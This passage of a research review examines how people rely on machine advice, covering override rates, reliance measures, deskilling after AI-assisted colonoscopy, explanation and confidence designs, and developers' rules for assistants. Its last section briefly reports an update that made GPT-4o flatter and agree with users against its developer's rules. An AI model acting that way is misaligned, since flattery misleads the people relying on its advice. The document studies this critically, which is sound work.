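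A high share of appropriate overrides can also be misleading. Suppose 20 alerts in 1,000 matter. One doctor dismisses 900 without reading them, including 18 of the 20. Another reads them all and also dismisses 900, including only two of the 20. The first doctor's overrides are appropriate 98% of the time and the second's 99.8%, so the two look almost equally careful, although the first missed nine times as many dangerous combinations. A hospital should therefore measure the share of important alerts its doctors accept, as well as the share of their overrides that were justified.

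Researchers usually judge whether an override was justified by asking other clinicians to read the patient's record. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, a researcher and a senior doctor reviewed 300 overrides without knowing how often each prescriber overrode alerts, and their judgments agreed closely. Reviewers can judge an override without waiting to see whether the patient is harmed, which avoids the problem of missing outcomes in the bail studies. But they can see only what is in the record. If a doctor dismissed an alert because of something the patient told her that she didn't write down, a good override may look careless.

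Hospitals also need to check whether the alert should have appeared. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, set out to assess both the alerts and the overrides in Saudi Arabia. If an alert is irrelevant for nearly everyone who receives it, removing it does more good than asking doctors to read it more carefully, because irrelevant alerts make the rare important one easier to dismiss.

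### Telling good overriders from bad ones

In all of these settings, people had facts that the machine did not use, or did not use correctly. How they used those facts varied a great deal. Allegheny's screeners did best when the record plainly contradicted the score. A family with several earlier referrals is at higher risk than a family with none, and the screeners could see that the score was wrong without estimating how much higher the risk was. Bail judges had to work out for themselves how much a missing telephone number or an aggravating factor should count, and most got it wrong.

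This is awkward for default deference, which allows an override when a person can name a fact the machine did not use. A judge who detains someone because he lives in another state can name a true fact of this kind, but it does little to predict whether he will come back to court. A stated reason therefore justifies an override only if cases with that feature turn out differently.

Judges can't easily learn from their own cases which facts outside the algorithm's data predict misconduct. A judge who detains everyone without a telephone number never finds out whether they would have turned up for trial. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of these facts were common among released defendants who committed misconduct. The feedback should also cover released defendants who behaved well, because a fact that is equally common in both groups doesn't help predict misconduct.

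A court deciding in advance which judges may override the algorithm would do better to look at their past results than at their job titles or years of service. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise. A judge whose earlier cases suggested a misconduct rate three percentage points above the algorithm's would, on average, be about two points above it in the later cases.

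One judge's record is seldom long enough to show whether that judge does worse than the algorithm. The average judge in the study had about 600 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of around 15%, the standard error from chance alone is about 1.6 percentage points, while the average gap between judges and the algorithm was only 2.4. The researchers could estimate that 90% of judges did worse, but they could not reliably identify which ones. A court that took away a judge's discretion based on 600 cases would sometimes pick the wrong judge.

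A court could learn more from the same cases by using the algorithm's data to build a model of each judge's decisions. A judge who consistently does better than her model is adding useful information, but if she does worse, her departures from it are mostly noise.

Radiologists are easier to test, because a hospital can give them old cases on which experts have already agreed. In the experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI's help, so a hospital would gain a lot from knowing who they were. Agarwal and colleagues cite later research which found that experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would improve. Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. A hospital could measure this easily by asking radiologists how sure they are of each reading before they see the AI's, then checking whether they are right about nine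 times in ten when they say they are 90% sure.

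## Whether people notice bad advice, and whether the ability lasts

Checking machine advice helps only if the person treats bad advice differently from good advice, and deferring by default depends heavily on the ability to do so. Experimenters can test this ability directly because they know which advice is wrong and don't have the problem of missing outcomes, which makes bail decisions hard to study.

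### Measuring whether people can tell

In most of these experiments, people answer a question, see the machine's answer and then answer again. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this procedure in 2023, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains and uses them.

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the machine was right. It is the share of those cases in which she switched to the machine's answer.
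- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which she kept her own answer.

In the earlier example, a program is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and a manager is right in 70. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 56 decisions and both are wrong in 6. The program alone is right in 24, and the manager alone in 14. If she switches to the program's answer in 18 of the 24 and keeps her own in 7 of the 14, her relative AI reliance is 18/24 = 0.75 and her relative self-reliance is 7/14 = 0.5. She is then right in 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 decisions, one more than the program.

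The two measures have to be read together, because a manager who accepts all advice gets a perfect score for relative AI reliance. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and switches to the advice in a share *t* of disagreements, will score *t* on that measure and 1 − *t* on the other, for a total of 1. A total above 1 therefore indicates that a person can tell good advice from bad at least some of the time.

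| What the manager does | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Decisions right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Switches in 15 of the 24 and keeps her answer in 8 of the 14 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 79 |
| Always follows the program | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Switches in 18 of the 24 and keeps her answer in 7 of the 14 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 81 |

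The manager who gets 79 decisions right can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but she would still get more right by following the program every time.

Both measures leave out the 62 decisions in which the manager and the program agree from the start. In six of these, both make the same mistake, and she has little reason to look again. The measures also require people to give an answer before they see the advice, as at least some participants had to do in 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A manager who opens the program and finds a finished roster may never form a view of her own, so these experiments could overstate how much people notice bad advice at work.

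### Are people with machines better than the better of the two?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread of results, a measure called Hedges' *g*. People with a machine did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the machine, by 0.23.

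The result depended strongly on whether people or the machine did the task better. The combination of the two beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the machine by 0.54 when the machine was better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with two tasks that one research team ran with the same kind of participants and equally accurate machines.

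| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A rough calculation supports their suggestion. Suppose each question has two possible answers, people's errors are unrelated to the machine's, and people never change an answer the machine agrees with. For hotel reviews, a person and the machine would disagree on about 48 questions in 100. To reach 69% overall, people must have got about 29 of those 48 right, or 60%. If they had always sided with the machine, they would have got 69% of the 48 right. For birds, a person and the machine would disagree on about 36 questions, and people must have got 31 of those right, or 86%. The participants seem to have been much better at judging advice about birds, where they could often see that the machine was wrong.

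This supports Green's doubt that staff can catch the errors of an algorithm that predicts better than they do.

Even if people do worse than the program on average, they may still notice some bad advice, as the manager who got 79 decisions right did. Many experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better joint results, though the evidence is tentative.

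Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. More capable systems have not removed the problem, at least in published experiments.

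The shortfall of 0.35 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the rest didn't include a figure for the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI system agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include. The broad agreement with the 2024 review, which used almost entirely different studies, is more reassuring than the exact figures.

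### When a machine keeps making the same mistake

A machine's mistakes should be easier to notice when it keeps making the same kind than when it errs at random. Von Felten and colleagues tested this with 46 people in the UK, who had to decide from a list of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease. The second tool diagnosed dengue too often because about 90% of the patients in its training data had dengue, an example of class imbalance. The researchers chose the patients so that both tools were right exactly half the time.

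| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 1.13 | 0.87 |

With the balanced tool, participants could tell good advice from bad a little better than chance. With the dengue-heavy tool, they resisted wrong advice more often but rejected almost nine in ten of the correct answers they needed. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants spotted the bias and stopped relying on the tool altogether. If so, those participants noticed the bias but couldn't tell which advice it affected.

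They also seem to have picked up some of the bias they were resisting. Seeing the dengue-heavy tool's advice made participants more likely to diagnose dengue, and over the 60 patients they chose dengue increasingly often even before seeing the advice. With the balanced tool, they chose dengue less often over time. A person's first answer is supposed to be an independent check on the machine, but repeated bad advice can change that answer.

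The study also looked at base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. In the standard example, ten of 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects eight of them but also gives a false alarm to 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only eight of the 107 women with a positive result, about 7%, have cancer, but many people, including doctors, guess a far higher figure. Someone who matches symptoms to diseases without considering that dengue is rare in Europe will likewise diagnose it too often. The dengue-heavy tool made this mistake worse, and the balanced tool reduced it.

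However, the scoring could count sound reasoning as a mistake. The researchers told participants that dengue was very rare and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases, but then gave them many patients who had it. A participant who rejected a dengue diagnosis because the disease is so rare would have been reasoning well about real Europeans, but would still have been counted as rejecting correct advice if the invented patient had dengue. This may partly explain the very low score of 0.12.

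Trained clinicians also reject a good deal of correct advice. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies covering MRI scans, heart tracings, X-rays and endoscopy. Clinicians and the AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but agreement alone does not show that the advice influenced the clinicians.

The researchers also measured how clinicians responded when they disagreed with the AI. In the MRI study, clinicians scored 6.94 on "self-anchoring", where a score of 1 would mean they were as likely to keep a wrong answer against correct advice as to switch. If both outcomes were fairly rare, the clinicians accepted only about one in eight of the corrections they needed. The AI had the most influence on X-ray decisions. So the same policy of letting clinicians decide after seeing the advice can produce mostly useful changes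 in one department and very few in another.

### Advice from chatbots

A chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose and can be questioned, which could help a user notice a mistake but could also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *To rely or not to rely?* (2025), 400 people answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated quantities from pictures. They answered alone, saw advice from a language model and answered again. The researchers tested three changes to the advice that were meant to help people rely on it more sensibly. The changes reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve people's ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

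The two reliance measures help explain how this can happen. Suppose a warning makes a manager keep her own answer more often when she disagrees with a program, by 20 percentage points whether the program is right or wrong. Her relative self-reliance rises by 0.2 and her relative AI reliance falls by 0.2, so she has become more sceptical without getting better at spotting mistakes. In some parts of the experiment, people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so we can't assume they will feel unsure when they most need to check.

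Personal advice is harder to study because there are no correct answers to check it against. In a 2025 randomised trial of about 2,300 people in the UK, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute asked what people did with the advice and how they felt afterwards. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks later, the advice had improved their well-being no more than a casual conversation with the chatbot.

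People therefore seem ready to act on personal advice from a machine even without evidence that it makes them better off. But this doesn't show that they relied on it too much. The advice was rarely unsafe, a good career decision may take years to benefit someone, and some good advice makes people unhappy for a while. Participants also reported their own behaviour, so the 75% figure may be too high.

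Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asking which advisers people would choose. Their 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or spend more time with one's children. The researchers gave each participant three chatbots that treated her values differently. For someone who cares most about the people close to her, the chatbots might answer as follows.

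| Chatbot | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares her decision and her reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how she cares for her children |
| Shares only her decision | Keep the family time | Refusing now leaves her free for a bigger offer later |
| Shares only her reasons | Take the promotion | The money will help her care for her children |

When participants chose which chatbot to ask for advice, 40% of the time they picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision. They picked it about ten percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decision, and eight points more often than the one that shared both. People may want an adviser who cares about the same things but gives them an argument they hadn't considered. That would be a sensible way to judge whether advice serves their aims, because an adviser who agrees with their conclusion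 may still disagree about what matters.

The preference weakened when participants considered using the chatbots for new tasks, and no chatbot was consistently the favourite. Participants wanted none of the three in 12% of choices about consulting a chatbot and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. This caution is reasonable, since a person can reject a bad recommendation before acting on it but may discover a bad action only after the chatbot has taken it.

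The study doesn't show how people respond to advice they have received. The tasks were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, not whether they followed its advice. They also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking directly. Someone who values her family above her career might still want the promotion. The chatbot counted as disagreeing with her would then be recommending what she already wanted.

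### Correct advice that does not apply

The main reservation about all this research is that few experiments resemble the decisions people make with machine advice in real life. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that research on human–computer interaction largely overlooks the need for realistic decisions. Of the 22 papers covered in the companion review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 relied on lay people or online workers, seven used a simulated AI, and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

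Participants who were paid a few pounds to judge invented hotel reviews had little reason to check the advice carefully, and they had no information about the hotels that the machine lacked. A shop manager has to deal with any problems in Saturday's roster and knows about the goods lift, so real users could notice more bad advice than these participants did. They could also notice less, because a manager has many other jobs to do and no experimenter has asked her to think about the advice.

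Most of these experiments count advice as good if it matches an answer key, so they test whether people notice incorrect advice, but seldom whether they notice that correct advice answers the wrong question. Suppose the program correctly recommends four staff for the tills, but the manager keeps her own answer of five because someone must also stand by the lift. If the answer key covers only the tills, the researchers would count her first answer as wrong and her final answer as a rejection of correct advice. After ten such Saturdays, her relative AI reliance would be zero, even though all ten rosters were right for the shop.

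We know a little more about whether people notice that advice doesn't fit a particular case. Allegheny's screeners often recognised that a score was too low for the family they were assessing. By contrast, participants in experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong gave the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. Neither study tested whether people would notice that a machine had the wrong target or served someone else's aim.

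Researchers could test whether people notice irrelevant advice by mixing good advice with advice that has the wrong target, doesn't fit the case or serves the wrong aim. They would also need to ask participants for their reasons, because a manager who rejects every recommendation would reject all the irrelevant ones without judging relevance.

### Why a better machine can get less attention

Even someone who can notice bad advice has to keep looking for it. In experiments reported in Zelun Tony Zhang's thesis, lay people doing simple tasks were especially likely to rely too much on the AI when decisions were difficult and after they had used it repeatedly. The machine's errors are likely to do the most damage in difficult decisions, and employers who buy such systems intend them to be used repeatedly.

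In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people may pay less attention because the machine is good. In his model, a recruiter can follow the machine's advice about a job applicant or check it. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, checking makes her right 90% of the time, and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. Checking is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

- With a machine that is right 75% of the time, following it is worth only 0.75. She checks, and 90% of her decisions are right.
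- With a machine that is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85. She doesn't check, and only 85% of her decisions are right.

The better machine leads to worse decisions, but the recruiter isn't irrational, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the extra accuracy. Her employer may disagree, and could get her to check again by making a correct decision worth more than twice as much to her. A machine that is right 95% of the time would remove the problem, since following it would be better than checking.

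Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that needed mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which applicants were good at mathematics. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback on the first 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

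Recruiters with AI did better on average than those without, and those with the perfect AI did best. But recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI. The 75% group also spent more time on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the AI's recommendation less often. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI, probably because they had more to add when they paid attention.

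The evidence about accuracy is weaker than the evidence about attention. The difference between the two imperfect machines was clear only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and it was less certain for the decisions alone. The findings are also a poor reason to buy worse software, because in many jobs the better machine will still produce better decisions, and an employer who wants more attention from staff can change the incentives or the way the machine gives advice.

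The recruiters worked for about an hour, so the study cannot show that they lost any skill. If the AI had failed, those who had stopped checking could presumably have started checking again. Someone who hasn't checked for a year may find that harder.

### Whether skill survives routine use

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after.

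Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the cause was loss of skill, even experienced doctors lost it quickly.

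The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

The results with AI add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. AI usually raises detection, so workload or a change in patients may have lowered the rate for everyone. The unassisted rate was about six points lower than in the earlier period, but only about three points lower than the rate with AI in the same months, and some of that three-point gap would be the ordinary benefit of AI.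 This doesn't rule out a loss of skill, since doctors who had become less careful might also do worse with AI.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the study couldn't show whether doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention. A doctor used to seeing a box around each suspicious area may wait for one out of habit, but still be able to recognise an adenoma when she looks for it. She might recover within a day of working without AI, whereas a doctor who had lost the skill would need retraining.

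The evidence is firmer that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than other students. This finding may be more relevant to a new shop manager than to an experienced one. Allegheny's screeners and the Polish doctors had learned their jobs before the machines were introduced, but their successors will learn with the machines already in place.

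These results don't show whether losing unaided skill also makes people worse at noticing bad advice. The comparison between hotel reviews and birds suggests it might, since people judged advice better on the task they were better at. A manager who can no longer forecast sales can still read a notice about a street closure, but she may find it harder to tell that a forecast of 300 is absurd for a wet Saturday in January.

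A randomised trial could settle much of this. Hospitals that don't yet have the AI could introduce it in a random order, so that doctors at the later hospitals serve as a comparison group during the same months. All the doctors would regularly work a day without AI and read the same set of recorded cases with known answers. Testing them again after a few weeks without AI would show whether any decline came from a habit that fades or from a lost skill that needs retraining.

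Such a trial would need many more doctors than the Polish study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, it would need about 810 patients examined without AI in each group if their results were independent. But results for patients of the same doctor are correlated, because some doctors find more adenomas than others. If differences between doctors accounted for 2% of the variation in results, and each doctor examined 40 patients without AI, the trial would need about 1,450 such patients and 36 doctors in each group. Differences between hospitals would raise these numbers further.

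The recorded cases could also test, without risk to patients, whether doctors still notice bad advice. Some cases would come with wrong advice and others with accurate but irrelevant advice, such as a correct reading of last year's scan. If doctors who used AI every day became worse at finding adenomas but still rejected the irrelevant readings, the hospital could rely on the machine for detection and have the doctors check its advice. If they lost both abilities, a rule that a doctor must review every result would protect patients less each year.

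## How advice can be given so that its relevance can be judged

People might notice more bad advice if it were presented better. A supplier can explain the advice, state how confident the machine is, withhold advice that is likely to be poor, or ask users for their own answer before showing them the advice. These remedies can change how much advice people follow without making them better at choosing which advice to follow. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on machine advice often confuses these two effects.

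### More accuracy without better judgment

Suppose a program is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a manager who can't tell good advice from bad follows it in 50 of them. She gets 50 of the 100 right. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two remedies that would each raise this to 60.

| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Rejects correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Decisions right |
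|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Remedy A | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Remedy B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

With remedy A, the manager rejects all the wrong advice, but also a lot of correct advice. With remedy B, she follows almost everything, and all ten of her overrides are mistakes. A researcher who measured only accuracy would rate the remedies equally, but an owner who relies on her to catch the program's errors would get no protection from B. If she followed the program every time, she would get 70 right, which is more than with either remedy.

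A remedy can also raise accuracy while she remains unable to tell good advice from bad. If the program is right in a share *p* of decisions and she follows a share *A* of its advice at random, the share she gets right is

(1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*A*.

With *p* = 0.7, raising *A* from 0.5 to 0.7 raises her accuracy from 50% to 58%. A reassuring green tick beside every recommendation might raise *A* this much, but it would also make her follow more of the wrong recommendations.

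### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing features make people stop and think before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes how people seldom think carefully about each recommendation and instead develop general rules about when to follow the machine. Cognitive forcing is meant to counter this habit. In an experiment with 199 people, three forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with two simple kinds of explanation. The designs most helped people who already enjoyed mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

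Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. In that study, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

Having people answer before they see the advice can also change how often they follow it without helping them choose which advice to follow. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people classified everyday pictures with an AI's help. Those who had to answer first followed the AI less often, which brought the share of advice they followed closer to the share that was correct. But their final answers were less accurate, so they must have been worse at choosing which advice to follow. One possible reason is that people become attached to their first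 answer. The students Yaniv studied, for example, gave too little weight to advice that disagreed with their own estimates.

Before opening the program, a manager could write down anything unusual about Saturday, such as the street closure, without forecasting the number of customers. She is then less likely to forget the closure when she sees the program's forecast of 300 customers, and she has no forecast of her own to defend. None of these studies tested this approach, but it resembles the instruction to adjust an algorithm's answer only for private information, which helped participants in Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's experiment.

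### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation can help a person catch a mistake if checking it takes less work than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only under this condition. If a program explains that it expects 300 customers because a football match will bring in 60, a manager can look up the fixture in a few seconds. If the program instead prints the weights of 40 variables, making her own forecast would probably be quicker, so she will either ignore the explanation or take its length as a sign of quality.

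Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed two experiments and found little benefit from explanations. In one, the AI was right about 67% of the time, and participants followed it in 86% of cases when the explanations were fixed and 88% when they were interactive. Participants' decisions were correct in 61.5% and 60.7% of cases respectively, about what they would have achieved by following the same share of advice at random. With fixed explanations, they overrode the AI in about 14 cases out of 100, and the AI had been right in ten of these.

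In the other experiment, the explanations highlighted the features behind each recommendation. The AI was right 57.1% of the time.

| Explanation | Share of advice followed | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Highlights features relevant to the task | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Highlights features connected with gender | 56.5% | 58.0% |

Participants followed the AI less when they saw that it had used gendered features and more when its reasons looked respectable, but neither explanation helped them tell right advice from wrong. People may have good moral reasons to object to the use of gender. Still, the result suggests that listing the facts a machine used may not be enough to help people judge its advice, because they can react to the list without checking whether those facts matter in the case before them.

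*Who Does What?* warns that a language model's explanations may make people more willing to accept wrong predictions if they believe the explanations show how the model reached its predictions.

### Stating how confident the machine is

A confidence figure is useful only if it differs between good and bad recommendations. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 decisions. If it prints "80%" beside every recommendation, the figure is accurate but doesn't help a manager decide which ones to reject.

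Now suppose it prints "90%" beside 60 recommendations and "65%" beside the other 40, and both figures are accurate. If she is right 70% of the time in both groups, she should follow the program in the 60 and use her own answer in the 40. She then gets 54 + 28 = 82 right, two more than the program. But decisions that are hard for the program are often hard for her too. If she is right in only 60% of those 40, she should follow the program in all 100, so the confidence figures don't improve her results.

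Ibrahim and colleagues write that language models tend to give fluent, confident answers and can't reliably express uncertainty, and that their uncertainty is harder to measure than that of older predictive systems. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite 2024 research which found that first-person statements of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", can reduce overreliance when people look up facts. If a model attached such a phrase to every answer, people would also make less use of its correct advice.

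Designers can also vary the form of the advice with the machine's confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues describe systems that explain alternative answers when confidence is low and only the top answer when it is high. In the shop, the program could recommend four staff on a predictable Saturday and explain what would make five the better choice on an unpredictable one.

### Withholding some of the advice

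Withholding advice spares people some poor recommendations, but they may also respond differently to the advice they still receive. Wolczynski and colleagues studied this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each question had two good answers and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an answer, read the AI's message and could then change their answer.

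One group received advice on every question. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input could help, and saw "No advice available" on two questions in the middle. Both groups received advice on the last two questions, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's answer.

| | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
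| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else could be chance. The rise among self-rated experts is more interesting, because they tend to reject good advice. Among those whose first answers were wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always gave advice. When it sometimes withheld advice, acceptance was 61% before the first gap and 67% afterwards. Withholding advice therefore seems to have prevented a decline more than it increased acceptance. People who thought they were experts responded this way whether or not their first answers were accurate.

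Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people grow tired of comparing their own answers with the AI's. Self-rated experts who got less advice reported about 20% less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points. Constant advice may also have annoyed experts, since some of it was to swap one good answer for another. But how often they disagreed with the AI did not predict how much advice they accepted later.

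The advice in the experiment was never wrong, so accepting more of it could do no harm. With a real program, accepting more advice could mean accepting more bad advice. The AI also withheld advice at random, so participants could learn nothing from when it gave none. A shop's program could give a reason, such as "No advice: not tested on days when the street is closed." The manager would then know that Saturday was outside the validated domain, which she could not have learned from a forecast.

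### What a person needs to judge relevance

Most of these remedies are meant to help people judge whether the machine has answered its own question correctly. A manager who sees "95% confident" beside "four staff" can't tell from this whether the program counted the person at the goods lift. To judge relevance, she needs information about the target, the case and the aim. The table lists five ways to provide it, with the closest evidence from the experiments described so far.

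| What comes with the advice | What the manager can check | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Whether the roster covers the whole shop or only the tills | Only Zhang and Coston's tests, which were of language models, not people |
| The validated domain | Whether anyone has tested the program on shops like hers | No direct test |
| The facts used | Whether the program knew about the street closure | Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's participants predicted better when they knew which features the algorithm used |
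| A question about missing facts | Whether she knows something the program should take into account | Predictions also improved when people adjusted only for private information |
| The aim assumed | Whether she wants the cheapest roster or stable shifts | Users checked and steered data analysis better when they could edit its assumptions |

The evidence is strongest for the facts of the case, because an experimenter can easily give people a fact that the machine lacks and see whether they use it. The result about assumptions comes from a study cited by *AI Watchdog*, in which the software divided a data-analysis task into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit. That study comes closest to testing whether people can correct a target or an aim, since an analyst's assumptions often include what to measure and why. It doesn't show that a manager would notice that a roster was designed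 with the wrong aim.

No program can list every fact it leaves out, so it would help most to list the ones users are likely to assume it includes. The supplier could find these in the reasons managers gave for past overrides. If managers at 30 branches overrode forecasts because of street closures, the screen should show "street closures not included", even if nobody has worked out how to include them.

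### What developers ask of their assistants

A rostering program has the same target every week, but a chatbot's user sets a new one with every request. Developers therefore write general rules for how their assistants should find out what people want and advise them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about "the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate, and it recommends expressing uncertainty. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced an earlier version, says that OpenAI's models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", including by clarifying assumptions and giving critical feedback.

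Anthropic sets similar rules for its assistant, Claude, in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic asks Claude to distinguish what a person has requested from the goal behind the request and from standards the person hasn't mentioned. If a manager asks for the cheapest roster that covers the tills, for example, Claude should consider that she probably also wants the shop to be safe. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the person "really" wants.

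In the constitution, Anthropic also accepts reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for code she doesn't want to learn to write. If she has said she wants to improve her abilities, the same help may not be in her interest. Claude should avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. It should also favour "independent thinking over reliance on Claude", partly because an assistant that talks to so many people could make their views more alike.

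These rules would help a manager who uses the assistant directly, but they protect her less if the shop's owner has set it up for her. Anthropic allows businesses that build products with Claude to restrict what it discusses and reveals, and users may not see those instructions. Claude has only a weak duty to volunteer information, which a business reason can outweigh. The owner could therefore instruct it to keep wages low, and the manager might not find out. But the owner is not allowed to make it give her false information or deceive her in ways that could harm her, so she could usefully ask which aim the roster serves. If the assistant declines to answer, she at least knows that she has not been able to check the aim.

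An essay published by Lawfare argues that Claude's constitution may itself encourage people to trust the model. Critics of the constitution object that it treats Claude as if it had a person's moral character and borrows the authority of public law for a company's product. The warning is reasonable, because a published rule shows what a developer intends, but people deciding whether to take a model's advice need to know how it behaves.

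The evidence about behaviour is less reassuring. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do. For example, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too ready to agree with users and flatter them, although OpenAI's own rules prohibited this. That case is old and doesn't show how often newer models behave this way. But Zhang and Coston found more recently that models often fail to correct for a wrong target, which is also a reason for doubt.

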